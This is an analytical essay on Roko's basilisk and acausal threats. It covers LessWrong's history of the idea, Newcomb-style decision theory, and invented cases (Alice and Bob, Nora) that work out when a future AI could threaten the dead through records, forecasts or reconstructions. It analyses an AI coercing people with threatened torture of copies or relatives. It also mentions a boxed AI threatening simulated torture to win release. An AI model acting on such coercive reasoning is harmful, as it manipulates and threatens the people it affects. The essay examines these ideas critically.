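# Would a future agent have to rebuild a person's mind to threaten them, and could it?

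## The claim that a future agent could threaten people in its past

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful future artificial intelligence that would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user of the web forum LessWrong, writing as Roko, proposed it in 2010. It is named after the basilisk of legend, which kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk.

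The thought experiment is the best-known example of an acausal threat. An agent that will exist only in the future cannot send a message to people who live before it, so its threat can work only if the person it wants to influence (the target) works out in advance how it will behave. The target has to anticipate the agent's policy, which is the rule that determines how the agent responds to each thing the target might have done.

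### Roko's post and its reception

Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July 2010, a day after a post about donors torn between their families and the cause of preventing human extinction. Some of his readers gave money to LessWrong's parent organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to create a superintelligent AI that would act on what humanity would want on fuller reflection. According to LessWrong's page on the affair and *Roko's basilisk* on the sceptics' wiki RationalWiki, Roko reasoned that such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, since people die every day whom it could have saved. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who understood the danger of extinction and gave less than their whole disposable income to averting it, because the prospect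 of punishment would bring in more donations. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets. Roko suggested that donors could escape by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate the winnings, on the theory that the ticket wins in some branch of the quantum universe, but he concluded that nobody should build such an AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) stresses that conclusion because other writers had mistaken the post for an appeal for money.

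Most commenters on the forum rejected the argument, though some complained that reading it had put them in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, deleted the post within four hours and banned the subject until October 2015. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right but had feared that someone might repair the argument. He also doubted that any human knows enough about a future agent for the threat to work. The ban made the post famous. For several years outsiders learned of it mainly from RationalWiki, and journalists reported that LessWrong's users lived in fear of the basilisk, with little evidence beyond the deletion. A few people did worry. Roko mentioned one person at the institute who had nightmares. In a voluntary 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 142 of about 1,600 said they had felt anxiety about the basilisk, and another 189 said they had, but only because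 they worried about everything.

### Newcomb's problem and three answers to it

Roko based his argument on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and in particular on a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. In the puzzle, a being that predicts people's choices with great accuracy offers a player two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes, so the player's choice can't change their contents. The being put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

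According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The player's choice can't affect whether the million is in the opaque box, because the being has already filled the box or left it empty. Let *q* be the player's probability that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

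According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the being predicts correctly with probability *p*, a player can expect *p* × $1,000,000 from taking one box and (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. At *p* = 0.99, these figures are $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box is better news whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, so this result doesn't require a nearly infallible being.

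Logical decision theory is a family of views that includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the updateless decision theory of the cryptographer Wei Dai. A player who follows it chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The being made its forecast by working through some form of the procedure she is using now. If that procedure yields "one box", it yielded "one box" in the forecast too, and the million is there. She takes one box, as the evidential player does, but she regards her choice as more than a sign of what the being did.

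Evidential and updateless players choose differently in a variant of the puzzle where both boxes are transparent. The being puts the million in its box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone even after seeing it full. When the money is there, an evidential player takes both boxes, as a causal player does, because the choice can't provide any more news about what the box contains. An updateless player asks which policy would have been best to have before looking, and leaves the $1,000, because with a reliable predictor only people with that policy find the box full.

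Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right, and the logical decision theories are unfinished. RationalWiki's editors point out that Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory put off stating the algorithm formally, and LessWrong's contributors concede that nobody has fully formalised the updateless version either.

The same reasoning extends from a player and a predictor to two agents who each reason about the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself. If she follows causal decision theory, she notes that defecting pays more against a cooperator ($15 instead of $10) and against a defector ($1 instead of nothing). She therefore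 defects, her copy does the same, and each leaves with $1. If she follows a logical decision theory, she notes that she and her copy will make the same choice because they run the same decision procedure, so the real options are $10 each or $1 each. If this reasoning is sound, it also holds between agents who are far apart in space or time, provided each knows enough about how the other decides.

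### Alice and Bob

Roko noticed that what permits cooperation across time might also permit blackmail. LessWrong's contributors illustrate this with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist. Suppose Alice is alive today and Bob starts running a century from now. Events then happen in this order.

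1. Somebody writes down Bob's program, or a plan from which others will later build it, and Alice reads it.
2. Alice works out from the program what Bob will do if she pays and what he will do if she refuses.
3. Alice pays money into a fund for Bob, or does not.
4. Her act leaves records: an entry in a bank's ledger, a will, letters to friends in which she explains herself.
5. Bob starts running, reads the records, and rewards or punishes.

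Most of this is ordinary causation. Alice's act causes the records, the records cause Bob's response, and each cause comes before its effect. A bank responds to records in the same way when it fines a customer for a missed payment, and the long delay in Bob's case doesn't change the principle.

So Alice needs no exotic decision theory to feel the threat. Suppose she thinks that with probability *p* Bob will exist and will punish her if she refuses, and that paying would reliably spare her. Then her refusal would *cause* the punishment with that probability. If the punishment is as bad for her as losing an amount *h*, and the payment costs her *c*, a causal Alice pays whenever *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. Popular accounts often tie the danger to the target's faith in timeless decision theory, which is a mistake for a target in Alice's position. David Auerbach, for example, wrote in *Slate*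 in 2014 that the basilisk threatens only people who have committed themselves to such ideas. Alice may still need some exotic theory to explain why Bob would punish at all, but she can believe that theory about Bob while choosing her own acts by their effects.

Only Bob's reason for step 5 is acausal. By then Alice has made her choice. If she refused, punishing her uses up resources and cannot change her decision. Carrying out the punishment once the target's choice can no longer change is called follow-through, and the three theories differ on whether it is rational.

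If Bob follows causal decision theory, he does not punish Alice for refusing, because the punishment would have no useful effects. Alice can see this by reading his code, so he cannot blackmail her. If Bob follows evidential decision theory and has read the ledger, he does not punish her either. He already knows that she refused, so punishing her would not be evidence that she complied. He is in the same position as the player in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, who can already see what is in both boxes.

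A Bob who selects policies reasons differently. When Alice worked through his program in step 2, she was in effect running a copy of it in her head, so if she made no mistake, she got the same result that Bob gets in step 5. Bob therefore treats his decision as settling both what he does to Alice now and what she predicted a century ago. On this view, he also influences her choice, because her prediction influenced it. No signal travels back in time. The two runs of the program agree because Alice's knowledge and Bob's code both come from the plan in step 1.

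A little arithmetic shows what such a Bob would have to believe. Let *b* be the value to him of Alice's payment and *k* the cost of punishing her. Let *q*₁ be the probability that she pays if his policy is to punish refusal, and *q*₀ the probability that she pays if his policy is to let refusal pass. The punishing policy is worth *q*₁*b* − (1 − *q*₁)*k*, and the lenient policy is worth *q*₀*b*, so punishing is the better policy only if

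(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *b* > (1 − *q*₁) × *k*.

As an invented example, suppose the payment is worth $1 million to Bob and punishing Alice costs him $10,000. If the punishing policy goes with a rise in the chance of payment from 10 to 20 per cent, Bob gains $100,000 and spends $8,000 on average. If Alice would have done the same under either policy, the left side is zero, and Bob spends $9,000 on average and gains nothing. A causal Bob at step 5 is always in this second situation, because nothing he decides then can affect whether she paid. The dispute over acausal threats is about whether he may count a gain above zero on the left side.

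A simpler version of Bob doesn't weigh his options and punishes refusers only because his program contains a fixed instruction to do so. Alice has good reason to be wary of him too, but his threat is not acausal in any interesting sense. The person who wrote the instruction and let her read it has threatened her in the usual way, using a machine to carry out the threat. The threat comes from the future agent itself only if that agent's own reasoning produces the policy of punishing.

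Roko's AI poses a weaker threat than Bob because nobody today has its source code or can be certain that it will exist. According to LessWrong, no one has formally demonstrated that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, even between agents who know each other perfectly. The idealised case of Alice and Bob is useful because it separates what Bob learns about Alice, by looking at records, from what he is supposed to influence.

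### An agent in a disconnected world

Bob acts after Alice, so if the ledger survives, he can check what she did without forming any theory of her character. The being in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, has to predict what the player will do because it acts first.

Some acausal threats do require prediction. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong contributor quoted on RationalWiki, gives an example in which a man named Tom Carmody lives in New York and an AI named Egbert exists in another world. Nothing in either world affects the other. Egbert will torture puppies unless Tom buys the complete works of the science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert "knows" of Tom only because it has chosen to simulate a possible human with Tom's traits, and Tom "knows" of Egbert only because he happened to imagine an AI with Egbert's traits and took the daydream seriously.

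Whether Tom buys the books or refuses to, his act leaves records in New York, but none of them reaches Egbert. Egbert has only its simulation, and if the simulated Tom decides differently from the real one, Egbert will never be able to correct it from those records. The threat therefore depends on how closely the simulation follows the way Tom decides. The victims in Porter's example are puppies, so Egbert needs a simulated Tom only to find out what Tom would do.

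The case also differs for the target. Tom's purchase cannot cause anything in Egbert's world, so if he considers only what his choices cause, he has no reason to buy a single volume, even if he is certain that Egbert exists and means its threat. Alice, reasoning the same way and equally certain about Bob, would pay. With Bob, only the link from his policy to Alice's choice is acausal. Egbert's threat also depends on a second acausal link, from Tom's choice to Egbert's response.

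Discussions of Roko's basilisk often confuse the two cases. RationalWiki first describes the AI as a being from our future that punishes people who died decades or centuries before, but elsewhere as something in a possible universe that cannot interact with ours. It also explains the AI's power by its "capacity for extremely accurate predictions", which fits Egbert better than Bob. One source of the confusion is Roko's post, which combined a threat from an AI in humanity's own future with a scheme for trading with AIs in other branches of the quantum universe. LessWrong discussions of acausal trade, the cooperative counterpart of the acausal threat, often concern partners in universes that cannot interact with ours. One commenter in the thread *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* described such trade as giving another agent what it wants if that agent would do the same for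 us in other conditions, or "in another part of the multiverse".

The case of Alice and Bob is a better guide to claims about our own world's future, because a later agent could have records of people in its past. Fire, decay and deletion may leave it with few, though.

### Whom the agent would punish

Alice will be dead when Bob reads the ledger. He can find out that she refused to pay, but he can no longer punish her. Retellings of Roko's argument introduce a simulation at this point.

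It is doubtful how much of the simulation idea came from Roko. In a passage quoted by LessWrong's page, RationalWiki and the news site IFLScience, he wrote that the AI might have committed itself to "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave too little. In RationalWiki's longer extract, he added that life after the AI's arrival might be pleasant for people who were "currently ignoring the problem" and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". Neither sentence mentions copies, and the natural reading is that he meant living people who survive until the AI arrives. In RationalWiki's paraphrase of the post, however, the AI might simulate donors to predict their behaviour, then punish the simulations for it to influence the originals. Roko may have meant that the AI would punish both living people and simulations. LessWrong deleted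 the post, and even the academic literature relies on a second-hand text. Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, which discusses the thought experiment as a form of implicit religion, cites the post from a copy on RationalWiki.

Later writers made the copy central to the story. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, the AI coerces you by threatening "to clone you and torture your clone". Another blogger, in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, scornfully reports the reasoning behind this: a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so making one would bring you back to life. An AI could punish surviving donors using a list of names and sums, but to punish the dead it would need a reconstruction, which can mean any model or being, crude or exact, made later to stand for a past person.

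RationalWiki makes two objections to the reconstruction. The first is that simulating a dead person accurately would take an enormous amount of data that no longer exists, and recovering it would require reversing entropy, that is, undoing the physical scattering of the traces. The second is that the target need not care about the copy. It would undergo things that she never underwent, and a person who does not regard a copy as herself has no reason to fear for it on her own account. In the terms used for Bob, a target who is unmoved by the copy's fate pays no more often under the punishing policy than under the lenient one, so the punishing policy is a waste. Some LessWrong users nevertheless accepted enough of the story that they tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no future AI could rebuild them.

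Both the retellers and these critics assume that the threat to a dead person depends on a reconstruction good enough to be that person, or at least good enough for her to care about it as she cares about herself. Alice's case gives reason to doubt this, because Bob can learn what she did from a ledger, and her decision to pay or refuse depends on what she expects while she is alive. Would Bob have to rebuild her mind to threaten her? If he tried, would enough of Alice be left to rebuild, and would the result be Alice?

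## What a reconstruction would be for, and how faithful each use needs it to be

Nora is an invented person. In 2030 a friend tells her that a powerful AI may exist by the end of the century, that it will punish everyone who knew about it and did not help to pay for it, and that it will reach the dead by rebuilding their minds. Nora writes back that she isn't giving anything, and she never does. She dies in 2040, and her family cremates her body. She leaves messages, posts on public websites and a few recordings. The agent starts running in 2100. For the sake of argument, it selects policies, as one version of Bob did, and its policy is to punish people like Nora.

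### Four uses of a reconstruction

The agent might want to reconstruct Nora to find out what she did, to predict how she would respond to a threat, to have something to harm, or to make her doubt, in 2030, that she is the original Nora. Writers on the basilisk often don't separate these purposes. In RationalWiki's paraphrase of Roko's post, for example, the AI uses one simulation for both prediction and punishment.

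To find out what Nora did, the agent has to establish whether she knew of the threat and whether she gave anything. Her message to the friend settles both points if it survives. If it doesn't, the agent could build a model of her to predict whether she would have given anything, but the prediction would be a guess. An exact copy of her brain as it was in 2040 would help mainly as another record, because it would contain her memories of 2030.

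An agent that acts seventy years after Nora's choice still has a use for forecasting. A record of what she did under the threat doesn't show what she would have done without it, and the policy benefits the agent only if the threat makes a difference. Bob had to compare *q*₁, the chance of payment under the threat, with *q*₀, the chance without it. Nora's refusal is a single observation about *q*₁ and gives no direct evidence about *q*₀. To estimate both, the agent needs a model that it can run with and without the threat.

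With Bob's figures, the threat has to raise the chance of payment by more than 0.8 percentage points. A model of one person would have to be extremely accurate to detect an effect that small. But the policy covers everyone who heard of the threat, so the agent can estimate the average effect over thousands of people without modeling Nora in particular.

A forecast also doesn't require a simulation that thinks and feels. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on how agents might reach agreements without communicating, argues that simulation is an inefficient way for two agents to reason about each other. If A simulates B while B simulates A, each simulation contains another, without end. The two can instead write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, using constructions related to Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Such an argument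 can support itself without an infinite regress. This is a way for one agent to predict another without running the other's mind, though it doesn't apply directly to Nora, because she is not a formal system and nobody could prove theorems about her from a few messages.

A reconstruction that the agent means to harm has to be able to suffer, or at least Nora has to expect that it will. A program that predicted all her choices but felt nothing would not serve this purpose. How closely the victim has to resemble her depends on what she cares about in 2030. The victim has to be Nora herself if she fears only for herself, but a cruder likeness might be enough if she would pity any creature that had her memories.

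Nora also has to have foreseen this kind of punishment. Discussing another user's question, Horosphere, a LessWrong user who takes the basilisk seriously, sees no reason why it can't be rational to punish a copy of a past person because the original imagined having a future duplicate. Even if that is right, the copy is useful only because the original imagined it. Nora's friend told her that the agent rebuilds people. If she had read only the surviving quotations from Roko, which don't mention copies, the prospect of a copy's suffering could not have influenced her.

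Doubt about whether she is a simulation puts a different kind of pressure on Nora. RationalWiki's editors trace the idea to "The AI in a box boxes you", a LessWrong post that Stuart Armstrong wrote in February 2010, and add that Roko did not use it. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* describes a similar scenario, in which a confined AI tells its keeper that unless he lets it out, it will create billions of simulations of him and torture them, and that he may already be one of them. The keeper then has reason to worry both about the copies and about himself. The commenter believed that a person playing the AI in an experiment had once won release with a similar argument, but gave no details.

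In Nora's case, the agent would run beings in 2100 who seem to themselves to be Nora making up her mind in 2030. If she is one of them, the agent can punish her refusal directly. The study of self-location, or how to reason about who and where one is, addresses how likely she should think this is. The copy has to match Nora as she was before she decided. A being that wakes in 2100 remembering her refusal and her last illness can't make her doubt who she is, because in 2030 she can tell that she is not that being. The agent might still find that being well suited to punishment.

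### Grades of likeness

Five terms cover what the agent might have or make.

- A record is any trace of Nora that survives outside her brain, such as a message, a recording or a friend's memory of her. Records are the material for a reconstruction.
- A behavioural model forecasts what she would say or do, with no claim to work as her mind did. A program that imitates her posts is a simple example.
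- An emulation reproduces the causal workings of her particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its mental life.
- A subjective duplicate has present experiences and apparent memories that nobody could tell from Nora's own from the inside.
- A continuation is a reconstruction that is the same person as Nora, or that has whatever relation to her makes survival matter.

The terms in the list describe different things, so they are not levels that each include the ones before. A behavioural model and an emulation differ in how they work. Whether something is a subjective duplicate depends on how things seem to it at a given moment, and whether it is a continuation depends on its relation to Nora.

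An emulation of Nora's brain as it was in 2040 might therefore forecast her choice in 2030 worse than a crude model based on her posts from that year, if she had changed her mind about such things in between. The emulation is also not a subjective duplicate of the younger Nora once it finds itself in an unfamiliar room in 2100. The agent could also invent a being that has the right apparent memories but whose mind works differently, so that a minute later it decides differently than she would. That being would be a subjective duplicate for that minute without being an emulation. A living person who loses ten years of memories in an accident is still the same person, so a reconstruction with similar gaps might be a continuation of Nora without being a subjective duplicate.

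A simulation that wrongly predicts whether Nora will refuse is a poor forecaster, but it could still be Nora. People often misjudge their own future choices, and a woman who faced an old decision again might choose differently without being somebody else. RationalWiki tells worried readers that if a simulator can't predict that you will refuse, its simulation is too poor to support conclusions about how you bargain, too unlike you to be worth punishing, or both. This argument treats predictive accuracy and being the same person as a single scale of likeness.

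The table gives the least that would serve for each purpose.

| What the agent wants | Least that would serve | Must it have experiences? | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find out what Nora did | Records | No | The facts of 2030: she knew of the threat and gave nothing |
| To forecast how she responds to a threat | A behavioural model, perhaps of people like her in general | No | Her way of deciding in 2030 |
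| To have something to harm | A continuation, if she fears only for herself; a reconstruction that can suffer, if she cares about beings like her; no reconstruction, if she cares about others | Yes | Whatever she would fear for in 2030 |
| To make her doubt that she is the original | A subjective duplicate | Yes | Her experience while she is deciding |

RationalWiki objects that a copy undergoes things the original never did. This objection doesn't matter if the copy is meant to create doubt, because the copy has to match Nora only until she decides. The objection matters more if the purpose is to harm the copy, and how much it matters depends on whether Nora would still fear for the copy after their lives had diverged.

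### The argument that the agent must rebuild her

The retellings with a tortured copy, and the objections to them, rely on an argument that is seldom stated in full. The argument, applied to Nora, is as follows.

1. Nora is dead when the agent acts.
2. A threat can influence Nora only if it endangers something she cares about.
3. Nora cares only about what happens to herself.
4. After her death, the agent can harm her only by harming a continuation of her.
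5. To make a continuation, the agent has to reconstruct her faithfully.
6. Therefore, the agent can influence Nora with a threat only if it can reconstruct her faithfully.

These steps are easy to overlook. Another commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* said that Roko's argument is fundamentally correct under three assumptions: the AI is powerful enough to torture people, "even posthumously", its values are utilitarian, and it reasons acausally. The commenter called the first assumption quite speculative but granted it for the sake of argument. Granting it means accepting that the agent has some way of harming a person who no longer exists.

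The conclusion holds only if Nora is right about the agent. The threat depends on what she expects in 2030, so if she wrongly believes that the agent can rebuild her, she has the same reason to comply as if it could. RationalWiki's editors compare the simulations to voodoo dolls, which harm only people who believe in them. The agent would use the fewest resources by letting Nora expect a reconstruction and never making one. In a passage reproduced in *Roko's basilisk* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky says that a blackmailing AI would much prefer that people believe the threat without its having to use any resources to carry it out.

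If the agent has to rebuild people, it must pay for the rebuilding as well as the punishment. Using Bob's figures, where the threat raises the chance of a $1 million payment from 10 to 20 per cent, the agent breaks even if rebuilding and punishing together cost $125,000 for each refuser. If they cost more, the policy loses money, and a well-informed Nora can expect the agent not to adopt it. If one of the premises is false, the agent could avoid the expense of rebuilding by making a threat that doesn't require it.

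### If Nora is still alive

Suppose Nora is twenty in 2030 and lives to be ninety. The agent then needs her name, her whereabouts and a record of what she did. It doesn't have to understand how her mind works, and her identity isn't in question, since the woman alive in 2100 is the same person who refused. Roko's surviving words fit this case best.

The threat now depends on how long Nora expects to live. If she considers only the effects of her acts, she pays when *p* × *s* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent will exist and will punish refusers it finds alive, *s* is her chance of living until then, *h* is how bad the punishment would be and *c* is what paying costs her. If she gives herself a one-in-four chance of reaching 2100, the threat is a quarter as strong as it would be if she were sure to reach it. A sixty-year-old in 2030 can almost entirely ignore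 it unless she expects medicine to lengthen lives greatly. If an agent can reach only the living, then the later people alive in 2030 expect it to arrive, the fewer of them it threatens.

A target who expects to meet the agent also has a strong motive to stop anyone from building it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* reports that in the discussion of Roko's post, a commenter named Gerard predicted that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates rather than money. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Nora has the same motive if she expects to die before the agent is built but fears for a copy or for her family. Only a target with nothing at stake lacks this motive, and the agent can't influence her with threats either.

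### What could harm her after her death

The premise that a threat must endanger something Nora cares about is hard to dispute. If the agent threatens to rename a crater on the Moon that she has never heard of, she is no more likely to pay. But the premise doesn't require the victim to be Nora. In LessWrong's example, Bob does things that Alice dislikes if she has not paid him, but the example doesn't require those things to happen to Alice.

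Suppose the agent threatens to publish Nora's private messages in 2100, with a commentary designed to make her descendants despise her. The agent needs only the messages. If a ruined reputation harms the dead, the agent has harmed Nora without making a continuation of her, and the fourth premise is false. If the dead are beyond harm, Nora may still care in 2030 about how people will remember her, and then it is false that she cares only about what happens to herself. Either way, the agent can threaten her without rebuilding anyone. This threat is much weaker than torture, and it requires an audience still interested in Nora sixty years after her death, as well as embarrassing messages or convincing forgeries.

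Suppose that Nora expects the agent to make a copy of her but regards the copy as a separate person, like a twin sister. The threat could still move her, because she might do a great deal to prevent a twin's pain even though she wouldn't feel it herself. RationalWiki's claim that the basilisk is "meaningless" for someone with this view is therefore right only about the special concern that people have for their own futures. But if Nora would care no more about the copy than about any other person in pain, the agent gains nothing by making its victim resemble her.

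Whether a continuation requires a faithful reconstruction depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers dispute. If Nora cannot survive without her body, then the cremation ended her, and no amount of detail in a reconstruction will bring her back. If she has a soul that the agent could somehow put into a new body, the body and the memories might not have to match hers. RationalWiki's editors describe the view that a copy is literally you as more or less a matter of choice, and say it gives considerable power to anyone who can make copies. They also report, without giving a count, that many people upset by the basilisk seem to hold this view. If they are right, those readers were afraid for themselves, and the argument for reconstruction applies to them.

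### Threats to grandchildren, strangers and animals

Most people care about somebody other than themselves. LessWrong's page on acausal trade considers the objection that an agent can't care about beings that it will never meet and that may not exist. The page replies that people do this constantly. They are distressed by suffering in distant countries and among people long dead, they grow attached to fictional characters, and they may regret the destruction of an ancient artefact even while other news reports call it a fabrication. These examples make the third premise implausible as a description of most people. They don't show how much anyone would pay, so the weaker premise that Nora would give up a large sum only to protect herself might still be true.

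The weaker premise is also false for many people, because they would give up a large sum for a child or grandchild. If Nora has grandchildren who are alive in 2100, the agent can find them through family records and punish them for her refusal. Institutions already influence people through what will happen to their families after they die. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* favours a milder basilisk that only rewards people who helped, and compares it to the pension that a soldier's family receives if he is killed. The promise of that pension can affect what the soldier does without anyone having to resurrect him.

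A threat to punish Nora's descendants may not move her, since in 2030 she may have no children and expect none. Any grandchildren she does have will have done nothing wrong, and some may have paid the agent themselves. Punishing them for what Nora did would give them less reason to pay, because their own payments wouldn't protect them. That is a problem for an agent that wants money from every generation. A benevolent agent, as Roko's was supposed to be, would have a further reason not to punish them, because it would count the suffering of innocent people as a loss.

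An agent could also threaten strangers or animals, without relying on family ties. Sachs's *Saving Toby*, an article on the law of extortion and blackmail, describes a website whose owner announced in the spring of 2005 that he would have his pet rabbit, Toby, slaughtered and eat him unless readers sent $50,000 by 30 June. By early May the owner claimed to have raised more than $28,000. If that is roughly true, people paid to protect an animal they had never met and that resembled none of them. Their payments didn't end the threat, because the owner apparently spared Toby on the day and then demanded 100,000 purchases. His readers had photographs of a living rabbit and a date for its death, whereas Nora would have to imagine both the victims and the agent.

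Egbert's threat to torture puppies unless Tom Carmody buys certain books is of the same kind, and the puppies don't have to resemble Tom at all. In Mitchell Porter's telling, which RationalWiki's editors quote, the Tom whom Egbert simulates is an arbitrary possible human who happens to have imagined an AI just like Egbert. This Tom is hardly a reconstruction, since Egbert did not build him from traces of anybody.

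Suppose Nora's agent copies Egbert's plan and threatens to torture puppies in 2100. It needs separate victims for each person who refuses to pay, so that the fate of particular puppies depends on Nora's choice. If it will hurt the same thousand puppies unless everybody pays, her payment will almost certainly save none of them, because someone else will refuse.

Because Nora cares about animals, she also has other uses for the money. She could give $1,000 to an animal shelter in 2030 and help animals she knows exist, or give it to the agent's builders on the chance that a future machine will spare some puppies. The agent can raise the stakes by threatening more animals, but then carrying out the threat takes more resources.

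This threat may be weak, but the agent could carry it out without simulating anyone, because the agent, unlike Egbert, exists in Nora's own future and can breed the puppies in 2100. All it needs from Nora's life is evidence that she knew of the threat and gave nothing.

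## What the agent must know about the person, and when records are enough

As with Alice's ledger, the agent needs only records to learn what Nora did. Her message to her friend would show that she knew of the threat and was refusing, and a list of donors would confirm that she never paid. The donor list is easier to get, because people who pay want the agent to know it and so have reason to keep receipts and leave copies where they will last. If most donors do this, a missing receipt is good evidence that someone didn't pay. People who refuse have no such reason to leave proof that they knew of the threat. An agent that couldn't tell who knew might punish everyone without a receipt, but most of them would never have heard of the threat, so the prospect of punishment can't have influenced them.

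### Whether the threat changes enough minds

Before adopting a policy of punishing refusal, the agent has to work out how much the policy would change what people do. Suppose that 1,000 people know of the threat, and that the agent gains 50 units from each person who complies and loses 2 for each punishment. If its policy were not to punish refusal, 10 per cent would comply anyway. Suppose also that the agent would carry out the threat, leaving aside whether it has good reason to.

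If the policy of punishing raises compliance to 12 per cent, 20 more people comply and the agent gains 1,000 units. It then has to punish the 880 people who still refuse, which costs 1,760. The policy loses 760 units. In the terms used for Bob, *b* is 50, *k* is 2 and *q*₀ is 0.10, so the policy breaks even when

(*q*₁ − 0.10) × 50 = (1 − *q*₁) × 2.

This gives *q*₁ = 7/52, or about 13.5 per cent, a rise of about 3.5 percentage points. At that level about 35 more people comply, and their payments just cover the cost of about 865 punishments.

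Every number in this calculation describes the group. Similarly, a legislature that sets the fine for driving without insurance needs to estimate how many more drivers will buy insurance if it doubles the fine, but it can do this without knowing how any particular driver thinks. The court that later fines a driver needs to know only whether he was insured.

The agent might estimate the effect by comparing people who heard of the threat with similar people who didn't. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the agent couldn't reliably tell a rise of 2 points, which loses money, from a rise of 3.5. With 100,000 in each group, the standard error would be about 0.14 points, and the agent could tell them apart. Larger groups wouldn't correct for the fact that people who hear about such threats are often already interested in AI, and may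 be readier to give to its builders for other reasons. The comparison also measures the effect of hearing of the threat, which is the same as the effect of the agent's policy only if people would have heard or believed something different if the agent were going to be lenient.

Missing evidence about who knew of the threat can matter more than these errors. Suppose the 1,000 people live among 999,000 others who never heard of the threat and never gave, and the agent can't tell the two groups apart. If it punishes everyone without a receipt, it carries out 999,000 further punishments, costing almost 2 million units, to gain 20 extra payments. It would do better to punish only people whose own words show they knew of the threat.

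### What a forecast of each person would add

Suppose the threat raises compliance from 10 to 12 per cent and doesn't provoke anyone who would have paid into refusing. Of the 1,000 people, 100 comply with or without the threat, 20 comply only because of it, and 880 refuse regardless. The agent loses money because it has to punish the 880. If it could tell who was in each group, it could adopt a policy of punishing refusal only by people whom the threat would have moved. All 20 of them comply, so it never has to punish anyone, and it gains 1,000 units minus the cost of forecasting.

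Much cruder forecasts would also help. Suppose a model picks out 100 people who wouldn't pay without a threat but might pay with one, including 15 of the 20 who would. If the agent applies its policy only to those 100, it gains 750 units from the 15 who comply and loses 170 punishing the other 85. The policy then gains 580 units overall instead of losing 760. In general, a person who wouldn't otherwise pay is worth threatening if the threat has more than a 2/52 chance, or about 4 per cent, of making her pay.

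Two things reduce this benefit. First, the people in the chosen group have to expect the policy to apply to them, and in 2030 Nora can't see the agent's list. Anyone who has no idea whether they are on it, Nora included, will treat themselves as an average case. Second, the narrow policy rewards stubbornness. If Nora learns that the agent spares people whom no threat could have moved, she can protect herself by becoming such a person, and she gives up nothing by doing so.

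So an agent with good records and a large enough effect on the group can adopt the policy without modeling individuals, though modeling them would let it use fewer resources.

### When no record of the choice survives

Egbert exists in a different world from Tom Carmody and can never check whether Tom bought the books. Nora's agent would be in a similar position if every trace of what she gave had been lost but enough other information survived for it to predict her choice. It would then punish her if it predicted that she would refuse.

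Let *e* be Nora's credence that the agent exists and follows through, *H* the harm it would do to her, and *C* the cost to her of complying. Let *a* be the accuracy of the forecast, meaning the probability that it matches her choice, whichever choice she makes. If she refuses, the agent forecasts this correctly with probability *a*, so she can expect a loss of *eaH*. If she complies, she loses *C* for certain, and the agent wrongly forecasts a refusal with probability 1 − *a*, so she can expect a loss of *C* + *e*(1 − *a*)*H*. On evidential reasoning, complying is better when

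*C* + *e*(1 − *a*)*H* < *eaH*,

which simplifies to

*e*(2*a* − 1)*H* > *C*.

A forecaster that does no better than a coin toss has an accuracy of 0.5. The left side is then zero, so Nora has no reason to pay, however severe the punishment.

Newcomb's problem is a special case of this condition. A player who takes one box gives up *C* = $1,000 for a better chance of *H* = $1 million. She is sure that the predictor exists, so *e* is 1. The condition then gives the familiar accuracy threshold of 50.05 per cent.

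In Newcomb's problem, the forecast only has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, because the player is certain that the predictor exists. Nora is not sure that her agent will exist. If she gives it a 1 per cent chance and the stakes are the same, the forecast has to be right more than 55 per cent of the time. At a 0.1 per cent chance, even a perfect forecast gives her no reason to pay.

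The condition also assumes that the agent is equally good at recognising people who refuse and people who comply. If 900 of the 1,000 people refuse, an agent that forecast a refusal from everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time, yet nobody would have a reason to pay, because it would punish them whatever they did. What matters to Nora is how far her choice changes her chance of punishment. If the agent exists and follows through, let *r* be her chance of punishment if she refuses and *f* her chance of punishment if she complies. The general condition is then

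*e*(*r* − *f*)*H* > *C*.

It applies to records as well as forecasts, and it shows how much protection Nora would buy by paying.

| What the agent goes by | *r* | *f* | Nora complies if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 1 | 0 | *eH* > *C* |
| Receipts, of which 60 per cent survive; it punishes everyone without one | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6*eH* > *C* |
| Written proof of refusal, which survives for 30 per cent of refusers | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3*eH* > *C* |
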